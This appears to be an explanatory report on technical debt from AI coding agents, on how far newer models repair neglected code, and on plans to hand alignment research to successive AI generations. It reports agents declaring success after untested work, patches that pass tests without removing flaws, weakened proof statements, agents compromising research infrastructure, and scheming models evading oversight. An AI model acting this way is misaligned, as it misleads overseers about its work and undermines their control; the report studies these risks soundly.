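Most of the extra warnings and complexity came from the projects having more code. Once the researchers allowed for size and speed, adopters' code was still about 9 percent more complex than that of comparable projects, but it had no more warnings. Debt probably doesn't account for the whole slowdown. The researchers estimate that complexity would have to increase roughly threefold to cancel the speed gain. They suspect that many developers became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it. All the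 projects adopted Cursor by March 2025, so most of the code came from much weaker agents than today's.

Anderson and colleagues cite a much larger change in duplication. The code analytics company GitClear found eight times as many duplicated blocks in 2024 as in 2020, and twice as much churn (the rewriting of recent code). Much else changed over those years, so the comparison with matched projects deserves more weight.

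Liu and colleagues tracked individual flaws in 302,600 commits explicitly marked as AI-authored, drawn from 6,299 public projects. They ran static analysis on the code before and after each commit and found 484,366 new issues. About 89 percent were code smells, patterns such as unused variables that make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. The AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they introduced (439,817 against 432,748), but they introduced about one and a half times as many security issues as they fixed.

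When the researchers checked the latest version of each project, 22.7 percent of the issues they could track were still there. The share was 22.8 percent for issues more than nine months old and 21.3 percent for those less than three months old. If debt lasted only until the next model, few of the old issues should have remained. The groups came from different periods and projects, so this is only suggestive, and perhaps nobody asked a newer model to fix the remaining issues. Still, the results show that better models can come out without the flaws going away. The study did not include a comparison with human code, and about one in seven of the issues the researchers checked by hand was a false alarm.

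*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), a careful experiment, found no evidence that AI assistance made code harder for others to extend. It recruited 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. The first group added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI assistants and some without. The researchers then gave these solutions at random to new participants, who had to extend them without AI. They took about as long with either kind of code, and the quality of their results did not differ significantly. The experiment took place in late 2024, before agents were common, and covered a single handover of a modest feature.

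These results are compatible. Developers who supervise an AI assistant can produce code that is as easy to extend as anyone else's, but trouble seems to arise mainly when a project takes in far more code than its reviewers can keep up with. In Texas McCombs' *AI Is Quick but Risky for Updating Old Software*, Anderson argues that AI also tends to create more debt per line than experienced engineers do. The 9 percent difference in complexity gives his view some support, but the experiment by Borg and colleagues does not.

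### Agents that build on their own code

Most coding benchmarks give an agent one task on code that people wrote, so the agent never has to build on its own earlier decisions. SlopCodeBench instead has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new requirement and its own code from the previous round, but it never sees the tests. None of the 15 models tested completed a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, met every requirement introduced up to that point at 14.8 percent of the checkpoints.

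Orlanski and colleagues also measured the state of the code. They gave each function a weight, or mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code),

where complexity is the number of independent paths through the function. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. It rises when an agent keeps piling new logic into functions that are already complicated. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match a list of wasteful patterns. For comparison, the researchers took the same measurements in 473 open-source Python projects.

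| Measure | Agents' code | Open-source projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share of histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |

The last row is the least reliable, because each step is a whole new requirement for the agents but a sampled commit for the projects. The direction is still clear. The agents' cost per checkpoint more than doubled between the start and the end of a problem. Telling the agents to avoid bloated code made their initial code cleaner, but in most cases it then deteriorated at about the same rate as without the instruction.

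Newer models have improved less on this benchmark than their reputation suggests. On Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra reaches 16.3 percent of checkpoints and Claude Opus 5.5 reaches 14.3 percent. GPT-6 Astra's best run is half as verbose as GPT-5.5's, but its erosion is slightly higher, at 0.56 versus 0.49. Teams that leave work for the next model should therefore expect it to add technical debt of its own, whether or not it can fix the existing problems.

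Performance also drops on other benchmarks when agents have to keep developing the same software. *Agentic Software* (2026) describes EvoClaw, on which success fell from over 80 percent on isolated tasks to at most 38 percent in continuous development. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) presents a benchmark with larger steps. Each of its 69 tasks is a chain of 5 to 15 requests, with a time budget of two to four hours per request. In one task, the agent has to write an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua from scratch and then update it in stages to version 5.5. The best of nine models, Claude Opus 5.5, completed every step in 18.5 percent of its attempts, and 38 of the tasks were never completed by any model. When agents failed, they often stopped early and reported success after testing the code only against their own expectations.

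Such low scores don't prove that debt is the cause. A model with an independent 82 percent chance of passing each step would complete a chain of eight steps only about one time in five, even if its earlier work never made the later steps harder. To isolate the effect of debt, researchers have to give an agent the same task twice, once starting from its own earlier code and once from somebody else's.

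In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on 100 sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted each later task twice, once after human developers had made the preceding changes and once after the agent had made them itself. Across 1,996 such pairs, the agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own changes. The gap grew to 14 points when the tests for all earlier changes also had to pass.

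Nearly all of this loss came from earlier mistakes still in the code. Two-thirds of the versions agents inherited from their own earlier work already failed at least one earlier test, and agents ended with every test passing in only 1.9 percent of those cases. Where the inherited code passed its tests and the next task still needed doing, agents did at least as well on their own code as on the developers'. They scored 2.7 points higher on their own code (95 percent confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1).

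This is good evidence for Graham's view that imperfect code does little harm as long as tests catch what breaks, but it comes from projects with short histories. The typical change was 17 lines long and the typical project had fewer than 2,000 lines, so a poor design had little time to cause trouble. The agents also never saw the tests that exposed their mistakes. A team without such tests is in the same position and may build for months on a feature that has stopped working.

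### What a neglected system can cost

Studies of code quality measure warnings and failed tests rather than the eventual cost to a company. Southwest Airlines incurred such a cost in December 2022, when a winter storm hit its operations in Denver and Chicago. According to Fortune (2023), the disruption grew when a crew rescheduling system could not keep up. FlightGlobal's *Southwest hit with $140m penalty for end of 2022 network meltdown* reports that other airlines recovered quickly. Southwest cancelled nearly 17,000 flights and stranded about two million passengers. The airline put the cost at more than $1.1 billion and later agreed to a $140 million civil penalty for its treatment of passengers.

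Anderson and his colleagues trace Southwest Airlines' operational collapse to technical debt in its scheduling software. AI had nothing to do with this debt. The system was about 20 years old, and Anderson says that Southwest had kept putting off the repair. A storm triggered the collapse, but other airlines recovered quickly, which suggests that the weather alone doesn't explain its scale.

The case shows that the interest on technical debt, meaning the extra work it causes, may not be steady. An old system can get through ordinary weeks with only minor trouble, and anyone adding up the extra work in those weeks would conclude that the repair can wait. Most of the trouble may come in a single week when the system has to do something unusual. A better model would then come too late to help, because nobody can safely replace an airline's scheduling software in the middle of a storm.

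## Whether newer models repair the code left to them

Leaving bad code for the next model makes sense only if the next model cleans it up. By late 2026, AI models had finished some work that people had neglected for years. They did best where a computer could check whether a repair had worked. Elsewhere, they often reported flaws faster than people could deal with them.

### Repairs inside Anthropic

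In April 2026, Claude shipped 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut errors in an API, an interface that lets programs call one another, by a factor of a thousand. This is a strong example of a model clearing old work. One engineer guessed that the work might have taken a person four years. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because fixing other people's bugs is slow and people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar code in mind. The guess is rough, since nobody did the work by hand, but the drop in errors doesn't depend on it.

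Claude also traced a fault after a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave it some text and access to the machines. It tried one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this usually takes two to three days.

Models can stop some faults from entering the code. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they go in. In a retrospective test, the company found that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site. That is a useful gain, since Anthropic considers the engineers who wrote that code among the best in the world at building such systems. But the reviewer would have missed the other two-thirds, and the estimate doesn't account for false alarms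 or for warnings that busy engineers might have ignored.

The evidence that Claude's own code adds little new debt is weaker. Many of Anthropic's staff believe that Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though not all agree. Anthropic forecasts that it will be better within a year. The company also reports that Claude succeeded at 76 percent of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but another Claude model judged the results. None of these estimates comes from outside Anthropic. On SlopCodeBench, the test in which agents extend their own code, the newest models have improved much less.

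### Proofs that software cannot crash

In October 2026 Anthropic and the start-up Theorem announced a repair project with a much stricter check, formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs reuse. Formal verification used to take experts years. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system core with only about 8,700 lines of code.

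OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes a project that started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any crash it. These tests cannot rule out a crash, because nobody can try every input. Software turned the existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, which are exact statements of what the program must do. Claude then had to prove that no input up to 64 megabytes could make the program fail. The finished proofs run to about 180 million lines. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One, in the widely used library libexpat, let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them.

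Nobody could read 180 million lines of proof, but a proof checker can verify them. The checker is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. Kleppmann (2025) pointed out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again. A team can leave this work to a model it doesn't trust, as long as it trusts the checker and the statement to be proved. The team can also set up the check before a capable enough model exists, so that whatever model eventually does the work has to pass it.

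People then have much less to read, as a Google DeepMind project shows. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. Their AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. Those lines describe how the processor behaves and what "secure" means for Signal. An agent drafted the specifications under human guidance, and the system accepted a proof only if it matched the approved version of them. Checking the trusted lines is still a serious job, but they are only about 1/250 the length of the proof.

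### What a proof leaves out

The 123 libraries are not guaranteed to be free of bugs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantee covers 239 places where a test enters the code, and a library may have other functions that no test reaches. The proofs also assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, but far more real machines use x86 processors, which are harder to model. This limit may not last, because *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes what Leip's security firm believes is the first published proof to cover a whole x86 program of a common type as it runs under Linux.

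A program can run without crashing and still give the wrong answer, so customers could pay the wrong price even if Claude proved that the booking code never crashes. Claude did prove that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which compresses data, conforms to the published standard. That was possible because somebody had written the standard, and few companies have anything as exact for their refund rules.

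Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that now that proofs are easy to produce, the hard part is writing the specification. They work for a company that sells verification, but their examples are convincing. In one, researchers gave an AI system a deliberately false algebraic claim: if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51. The right answer is 45. The system wrote the claim in formal language but restricted *x* to whole numbers. No whole number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable and a checker would have accepted it.

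They also cite an agent that produced formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. The computer accepted 89.5 percent of them as well formed, but only 60.5 percent meant the same as the original. A model that must finish a proof may weaken the statement, because a weaker one is easier to prove. The no-crash project largely avoided this danger because its specifications came from existing tests and because hardly anyone disputes that a library should not crash.

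### More flaws found than fixed

Many of the flaws that models find remain unfixed. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives partners access to its Claude Mythos models to search for vulnerabilities (flaws that attackers could exploit). Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source software and keeps a public ledger of the results.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a count of that ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. As of 2 November, the ledger listed 217 vulnerabilities as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers, the people who look after each project. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the fixed total rose by only 15 in about two months, while Anthropic's models produced nearly 12,000 new findings.

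The count of 217 is almost certainly too low. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, compared it with Anthropic's dashboard, which shows 629 patches. The larger number includes every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to the report. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its review with an advertisement. But the backlog has grown even by Anthropic's figures. The May figures below come from Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

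| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers patched a larger share of the reports over time, but the number still open tripled. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, so some of the open ones are false alarms that don't need a patch. Many of the reports are also recent.

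Far more findings have not reached a maintainer. By November, Claude had produced 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94 percent of those to be real. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Anthropic now lets projects sign up to receive reports that no person has reviewed. These reports don't have to wait for review, but maintainers have to check them themselves. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), the guide to this service, acknowledges that many projects already have more reports than they can handle.

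Maintainers' experiences with the reports vary widely. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 he published, he rejected 19 and confirmed six as low-severity flaws, with nine still to assess. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026), who develops the program-analysis tool radare2, describes receiving 372 at once, each with steps to reproduce the fault, and finding no false alarms among them. These reports were better than Stenberg's but harder to deal with, because pancake maintains more than a million lines of code, mostly alone and as a hobby, and his project's policy is to fix known vulnerabilities within 24 hours.

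He had already fixed everything that an OpenAI security programme found earlier in the year. This supports Graham's expectation that later models will find what earlier ones miss. It also means that a better model can lengthen a team's list of repairs.

Staffing accounts for some of the difference between projects. Mozilla shipped fixes for 271 flaws that Mythos had found in a single version of Firefox, but pancake points out that this took more than 100 developers about two months. Checking findings carefully before reporting them also seems to help. KIberblick, which runs a small search, gives every finding a second check and provides reproducible evidence before a maintainer sees it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80 percent of them.

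### Patches that only look finished

Models could also write the patches for this backlog. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested this in 2026 for *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, using ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious and complicated vulnerabilities. They varied how the models worked and what information they had. In some runs a model had one attempt, while in others it could use a validator's feedback or explore freely. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change anything else the program did.

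Few patches passed. The models often closed some routes to the flaw and left others open, or added a fragile guard that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. Sometimes they silently changed how the program behaved. The researchers concluded that highly automated patching is currently more likely to do harm than to fix the flaw. Bressers (2026) interviewed one of them in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, and the title gives a rough idea of the failure rate.

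The six cases were chosen to be hard, so they don't measure how models do on ordinary bugs, and newer models have come out since. The result also doesn't contradict Anthropic's success with its API errors. A company can see whether errors on its own servers fall after a fix, but if a security patch leaves open even one route that an attacker can use, nobody may notice until an attacker uses it. For a team that leaves security repairs to a later model, the worst outcome is a patch that doesn't fix the flaw but leads the team to mark it as fixed.

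### The steps that still need people

People still have to decide what the software is supposed to do. Suppose a new model finds that two of the three copies of the price calculation round the price for each guest, while the third rounds only the total. The model can merge them in minutes, but somebody has to know which prices the company promised its customers. Open-source maintainers make similar decisions when they sometimes leave a real flaw alone because it affects code that nobody can normally reach, or because the project never promised to protect against that kind of attack.

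Then somebody has to test the change. A model can write the tests, but if it got the rounding rule wrong, its tests will probably contain the same mistake. The most useful tests come from people who know which bookings caused trouble before, such as a group booking cancelled after one guest had already paid.

Somebody also has to approve the change and take responsibility for it. Anthropic has found that human code review became a bottleneck as Claude's output grew. Its automated reviewer can do part of the reading, but a company that lets it approve changes without a human is relying on a model to check code that a model wrote.

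Finally, the repair has to reach the people who use the software. Anthropic warns that a released patch may not be widely installed. The booking company runs its own website, so it can replace the code in an afternoon and restore the old version if the new one gets prices wrong. A maintainer whose library is used in thousands of other products can't replace or restore the code in those products.

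These steps limit how cheap a repair can become, a limit that computer scientists know as Amdahl's law: if one part of a job gets faster, the parts that don't will soon take up most of the time. This changes the waiting calculation. In the earlier illustration, a repair that costs 100 today came to 70.7 after a year's wait, provided that progress continued. That assumed the whole repair gets cheaper. If 30 percent of it is human work that gets no cheaper, the total becomes

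e^0.5 × (30 + 70·e^(−1)) + 10 ≈ 101.9.

Repairing the code later now takes slightly more work than repairing it at once, even though AI has improved exactly as planned. The 30 percent is only an example, but a team can estimate its own figure from how it spent its time on the last few repairs.

### Restructuring and replacing old systems

The technical debt in the booking code is mainly a design fault. Fixing it requires refactoring, which means changing a program's structure without changing its behaviour. An older system may need a migration, which moves it to another language or platform. Anthropic describes its 800 changes as bug fixes, and the proof project left the libraries' designs unchanged, so neither result shows that a model can reorganise a large system safely.

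Before a model can repair old code, it has to work out exactly what the code does. Tolmach and Klaus describe SysMoBench, a benchmark that tests something close to this by having models describe real systems in TLA+, a formal language for specifying how a system behaves. One of the systems was Etcd, a database that uses a well-known method called Raft to keep copies of its data in agreement across several machines. Claude returned what was essentially the textbook description of Raft, which passed every check it faced but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across the leading models, the descriptions scored nearly 100 percent for correct syntax but only around 46 percent for agreement with the actual program.

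Writing a specification differs from writing a replacement program, so 46 percent is not a success rate for migrations. But the same mistake would be serious in a migration. Old software contains exceptions that somebody added for a reason, and a model that substitutes the standard version would remove them. The new code would be easier to read, but the company might learn only from its customers that the exceptions were gone. The patching study found unwanted changes in behaviour even in repairs far smaller than a migration.

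Teams can catch many such changes by comparing the old and new programs' results on the same generated inputs. Tolmach and Klaus recommend this for comparing a formal model with the code it describes, and it works equally well for two versions of a price calculation. The programmers could generate a million bookings overnight and look at every price that differs. The method cannot prove that the versions always agree, and it treats the old program's mistakes as correct. It also requires the old program to be running, which is a reason to build the comparison before anyone switches it off.

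### Which debts models have cleared

Later models have cleared technical debt when it consisted of many separate faults and the code's owners could measure the result and release the fixes themselves. Anthropic's API errors were one example. Crashes in well-tested libraries may soon be another, since a proof checker can accept or reject a fix regardless of who wrote it. A team with this kind of debt has good reason to expect the next model to help.

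The evidence is much weaker for tangled designs and for old systems whose rules exist only in the code. Models have made vulnerabilities in open-source software easy to find, but repairs still depend on a limited number of maintainers having time to make them. A better model may write more reliable patches, but it won't increase the number of maintainers, and some projects, such as radare2, have only one.

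None of these projects was meant to reduce comprehension debt, and some may have added to it. The engineer who oversaw the 800 fixes would have needed a long time to study each one. If nobody studies them, the company has fewer errors but also hundreds of changes that no person there can explain.

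## How alignment plans hand research to AI, step by step

AI companies that leave alignment to future models usually plan to hand over the research gradually, using each generation of AI to align and assess the next, more capable one. Researchers call this bootstrapping. OpenAI has had some version of the plan since at least 2022.

### From a 2022 goal to a 2028 deadline

In August 2022 OpenAI knew of no solution to alignment that would keep working however capable AI became, and it thought that finding one would probably be very difficult. It therefore aimed only to align a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people, and so help solve the remaining problems. OpenAI would train models on human feedback, train models to help people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone, and train models to do alignment research. Its researchers would spend more and more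 of their time reviewing that research. Eventually, it hoped to "off-load almost all of the cognitive labor required for alignment research".

Jan Leike, one of the post's three authors, called such a system a "minimum viable product" for alignment, borrowing a business term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the phrase in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* and defines the milestone as AI that safely does every mental task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Such a system would only need to be trustworthy and able to help work out how to align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, without having the solution at the start.

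In 2023 OpenAI formed a Superalignment team to carry out the plan, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist. The team aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years, by mid-2027, and OpenAI pledged it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured so far. In Filan's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike said he wanted to automate one type of task at a time rather than replace one researcher at a time. He expected the rest of the field to automate ordinary machine learning work, such as writing and running experiments, so his team would concentrate on harder questions, such as which experiments would improve human oversight.

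Leike thought AI would have to do 99 or 99.9 percent of the tasks before the gain became really large. As with code repairs, the work left to people limits the speedup. If people still do 1 percent of the work at their old speed, research can go at most 100 times as fast. If they do 0.1 percent, the limit is 1,000 times.

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. OpenAI kept the plan, and says that the automated AI researcher it wants by March 2028 could also do alignment research. Under the 2023 schedule, people and AI would have solved the alignment of superintelligence by mid-2027, several months before the automated researcher is due. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to get safely from that researcher to AI that improves itself and stays aligned.

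### The bootstrapping loop

Suppose a company's best current model is Agent N. One round of the loop then goes like this:

1. People and Agent N research ways to align and test Agent N+1, a more capable successor.
2. The company trains Agent N+1 with those methods.
3. People and Agent N collect evidence about the new model and combine it into an overall safety assessment, a judgement of how likely the model is to be safe.
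4. If the assessment is good enough, the company puts Agent N+1 to work on Agent N+2. Otherwise it does more research or stops.

With each round, AI takes over more of the work from people. Leike expected the first automated researchers to work on aligning the next version of themselves, rather than tackle superintelligence directly. That next version could then try a wider range of approaches. He hoped that a later system might find methods very different from today's, perhaps with mathematical guarantees.

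The third step is the least familiar, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) illustrates it. Its section on misaligned models rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. Anthropic supports the last claim with its experience with earlier models, its use of training processes designed to be adversarial, details of how it trained these models, and its tests of them. This evidence isn't proof, so someone has to decide how much weight each piece deserves. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, so AI already plays a small part in deciding whether AI is safe to use.

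### What must hold in the first round

The first agent has to be good enough at research to speed it up. Carlsmith thinks this will probably happen in time, because an AI capable of causing a loss of control should also be capable of alignment research at the level of top human experts. The agent also has to do the research honestly where people can't fully check it, or people have to be able to get good work from it even if it doesn't. It must also be safe enough to use before anyone has solved the problem it is supposed to work on.

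OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that this last condition might fail. The least capable models that can help with alignment might already be too dangerous if they aren't properly aligned, in which case they would be little help in solving the problem. Filan put a similar objection to Leike. A good alignment researcher has to be creative, plan towards a goal and understand misalignment very well, and an AI system with those abilities sounds dangerous. Filan asked what problems would be left for such a system to solve if a company could already align it.

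Leike replied that aligning a superintelligence would bring many new problems, and that the order in which models acquire abilities is an empirical question. Developers can test how well a model deceives people or copies itself out of the company's computers, and compare this with how much it helps. He also thought that small, self-contained tasks would be enough, so the system wouldn't need to pursue long-term goals. Filan pointed out that even a small task, such as choosing the next experiment, requires knowing the overall aim. Leike agreed, but said people could supply the aim in the instructions without training the system to pursue it for years.

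His answer works better for an assistant than for a system that does 99.9 percent of the research. In its original post, OpenAI also found it reassuring that language models were not independent agents and so did not pursue their own goals. That no longer describes the models companies use for research. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used for training and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks.

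### What must hold in every later round

The same conditions have to hold at every step, each time for a more capable agent and with less human help. Each agent also has to align its successor well enough for the successor's greater abilities, and the safety assessment has to stay reliable as AI does more of it.

Small risks add up over several rounds. If each round has an independent 95 percent chance of going well, five in a row all go well only 77 percent of the time. For a 95 percent chance that all five go well, the company needs about 99 percent in each. But the rounds are not independent, because a well-aligned agent makes the next round more likely to succeed, while a scheming agent could corrupt the research, training and assessment of every agent after it. The early rounds therefore matter more than they would if the rounds were independent, and they are also when people can check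 the most.

### Why its defenders think the loop could work

One argument is that research is easier to check than to invent. The proofs that Claude wrote for open-source software are an extreme case, since a small program can check them. In 2022 OpenAI thought that alignment research was also substantially easier to evaluate than to produce, especially with AI help. It had trained a model to criticise summaries, and people who used these criticisms found about 50 percent more flaws, even in summaries that other people had deliberately made plausible but wrong. That is encouraging, but a new theory of alignment may be harder to check than a summary, because there is no original text to compare it with. OpenAI also warned that an AI assistant's subtle biases could carry over into the evaluation and even grow.

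Carlsmith thinks some kinds of research are easier to check than others. Checking is easiest when the aim is to improve a number, such as a model's speed. In sciences such as biology, people can test a hypothesis with experiments, and in mathematics they can check the proof. In philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they mostly have to think about whether an argument is right, and humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement that way.

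Carlsmith thinks much of alignment research looks like ordinary experimental science. For example, researchers could train a fault into a model and test whether a new method detects it. He would automate this work first, along with any research that formal methods can check. Many automated researchers could then improve the tools for judging the rest. They could test ways of using AI to help people check difficult work, study how models trained on checkable tasks behave on other tasks, and look for signs of scheming inside the models. With better tools, people might eventually trust AI with conceptual research too.

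The weak point is the move from research that people can check to research that they can't. Carlsmith doubts, for example, that the available techniques would let average online crowd workers evaluate new work in string theory. He is more hopeful about testing how models behave across many tasks and using the results to predict how they will behave where nobody can check. This could work very well for a model that isn't scheming, but a scheming model could simply behave well wherever people can check.

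Carlsmith also worries that human labour alone will be too slow. Once AI speeds up the research that makes models more capable, the improved models can speed it up further. If safety research still depends on a few people, they will probably run out of time unless companies hold back. Leike argued that a company can get more automated researchers by buying more chips, and that alignment would gain more than capabilities if automation helped both equally, because far fewer people work on alignment. But capabilities research may be easier to automate, partly because its progress is often easier to measure.

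Aiming for an automated researcher first also makes logical sense. If people could align a superintelligence by themselves, they could also align a system that only matches top human researchers, since that is no harder, and then use it to finish the job sooner. This indirect route might be possible even if people couldn't align a superintelligence by themselves. But the argument doesn't show that either route will succeed, and a company with an automated researcher could still use it mainly to build stronger models. Carlsmith thinks such a company might not give safety work enough time, staff or computing power.

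In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), gives a more specific reason for wanting AI's help. He considers generalization the fundamental difficulty of alignment. A model may learn to behave well in training, but nobody can be sure what it will do in a situation quite unlike anything it was trained on. He writes that researchers have no satisfactory theory of generalization and seem unlikely to develop one soon, "at least without the help of more powerful AI".

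This makes the plan somewhat circular, because people would need the theory to predict whether the more powerful AI will behave well while helping them find that theory. In the meantime they have to rely on tests. OpenAI's main method has been to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and Pachocki says the company can rely on this less and less. He wants companies to direct their increasingly automated research towards alignment and to coordinate on slowing down. He thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

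Fortune (2026) reports that many AI safety experts fear self-improving AI because alignment might not keep up with its other abilities. Pachocki shares the concern, so the disagreement is more about whether anyone has a better option than about whether self-improvement is dangerous. Carlsmith lists several alternatives, including a long global pause and computer emulations of human brains that could do the research faster, but he thinks relying on any of them would be unwise.

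### Deferring to AI completely

People can still check the work of an automated alignment researcher. Carlsmith imagines AI continuing the research while people evaluate it as it comes in and intervene only if they find a problem. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt considers the next step, which is deferring to AIs. By this he means letting them do virtually all the work of developing their aligned successors, manage outside dangers such as rival AI projects, and make the strategic decisions.

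Under full deference, people trust the AIs with everything and no longer have safeguards that would hold if the AIs turned against them. Many stages come before that. For example, a company might let AI run experiments without close checks but have people decide strategy until a later model is better at it. Even under full deference, Greenblatt wants the AIs to stay open to correction by a group of people, who would still make long-term decisions about values, such as how the world should be governed.

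He thinks doing this in a hurry would be extremely risky and would much prefer that people got more time, but his proposal is for a company that can't get it. If AI becomes so capable that people can no longer control it or compete without it, he thinks full deference is probably the best option left.

The first AIs wouldn't have to be perfect. Greenblatt hopes they could be in a "Basin of Good Deference", meaning that they are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors better in all these respects. Suppose a single number could measure a model's misalignment. If each generation passed on 80 percent of its misalignment, about a third of the original amount would remain after five generations, whereas at 120 percent it would grow to about two and a half times the original. The first case represents AIs inside the basin, and the second represents those outside it, whose faults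 compound in the way that Anthropic fears.

Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this basin exists but unsure how hard it is to reach. Making a successor wiser is an open-ended task, and people have no effective way to check the result. He thinks the extra work needed to stay in the basin could be negligible or ten times the work of making the models more capable. Given a good start, he gives the AIs perhaps a better than 90 percent chance of managing the risks with a lead of about a month over outside dangers. That estimate is a poor guide to the overall chance of success, because he mostly assumes that somebody has already ruled out scheming, which he considers a large part of the difficulty.

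### Why defer only slightly above the minimum

Greenblatt would hand the job over to AIs that are only a little more capable than it requires, which probably means AIs that think no better than top human experts. He has several reasons for not using smarter AIs, even though a company might expect them to do the job better.

Less capable AIs are less likely to scheme. They are also easier to oversee on any given task, so people have a better chance of training them to pursue what people want, including on work that is hard to check. If one is misaligned, it will find it harder to seize power. The company also gives up less than it might seem to, because AIs that think only as well as the best human experts might still work more than 30 times as fast. Their first jobs would be to improve the alignment of later systems and to work out whether anyone should build those systems.

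Nobody knows exactly where the minimum is. Greenblatt tentatively thinks, for example, that the AIs would not have to learn new skills as well as top experts do, since they could make up for it with more data. If he is wrong, the minimum is higher and so is the risk of scheming. The AIs would also need good judgement on confusing questions where they get little feedback, which even a model that is excellent at coding can lack. If more capable models turned out to have much better judgement, a company would have to weigh that benefit against the greater danger, and Greenblatt expects both to be hard to estimate.

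Greenblatt's advice also requires a company to notice when its current model is good enough, then stop and use it for safety work before training a stronger one. He admits that outside threats might sometimes justify building models too capable for people to be confident that they are aligned. A company worried about its competitors could easily persuade itself that this exception applies.

### How much of the work AI now does

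In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research divide the transfer of AI research to AI into execution, review and decisions. Companies have handed over most of the execution and nearly all of the safety monitoring, but people still make the most important decisions.

Before February 2025, Claude wrote only a few percent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase. That share was above 80 percent by May 2026 and above 90 percent by November. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company at any one time. At OpenAI, agents overtook people in total working time around June, and by November they worked 5.7 days for every day worked by a person. These figures measure how much agents work rather than how much progress they make. OpenAI's researchers also still have to step in often. Agents needed help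 at least once in more than half of their successful attempts at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

A better measure is how much of a task AI handles by itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* rates this on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August 2026, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude "leads" when it does most of a task from start to finish after a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve. In more than 90 percent of the work, Claude either led or worked one level below, where AI does large parts under close direction. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

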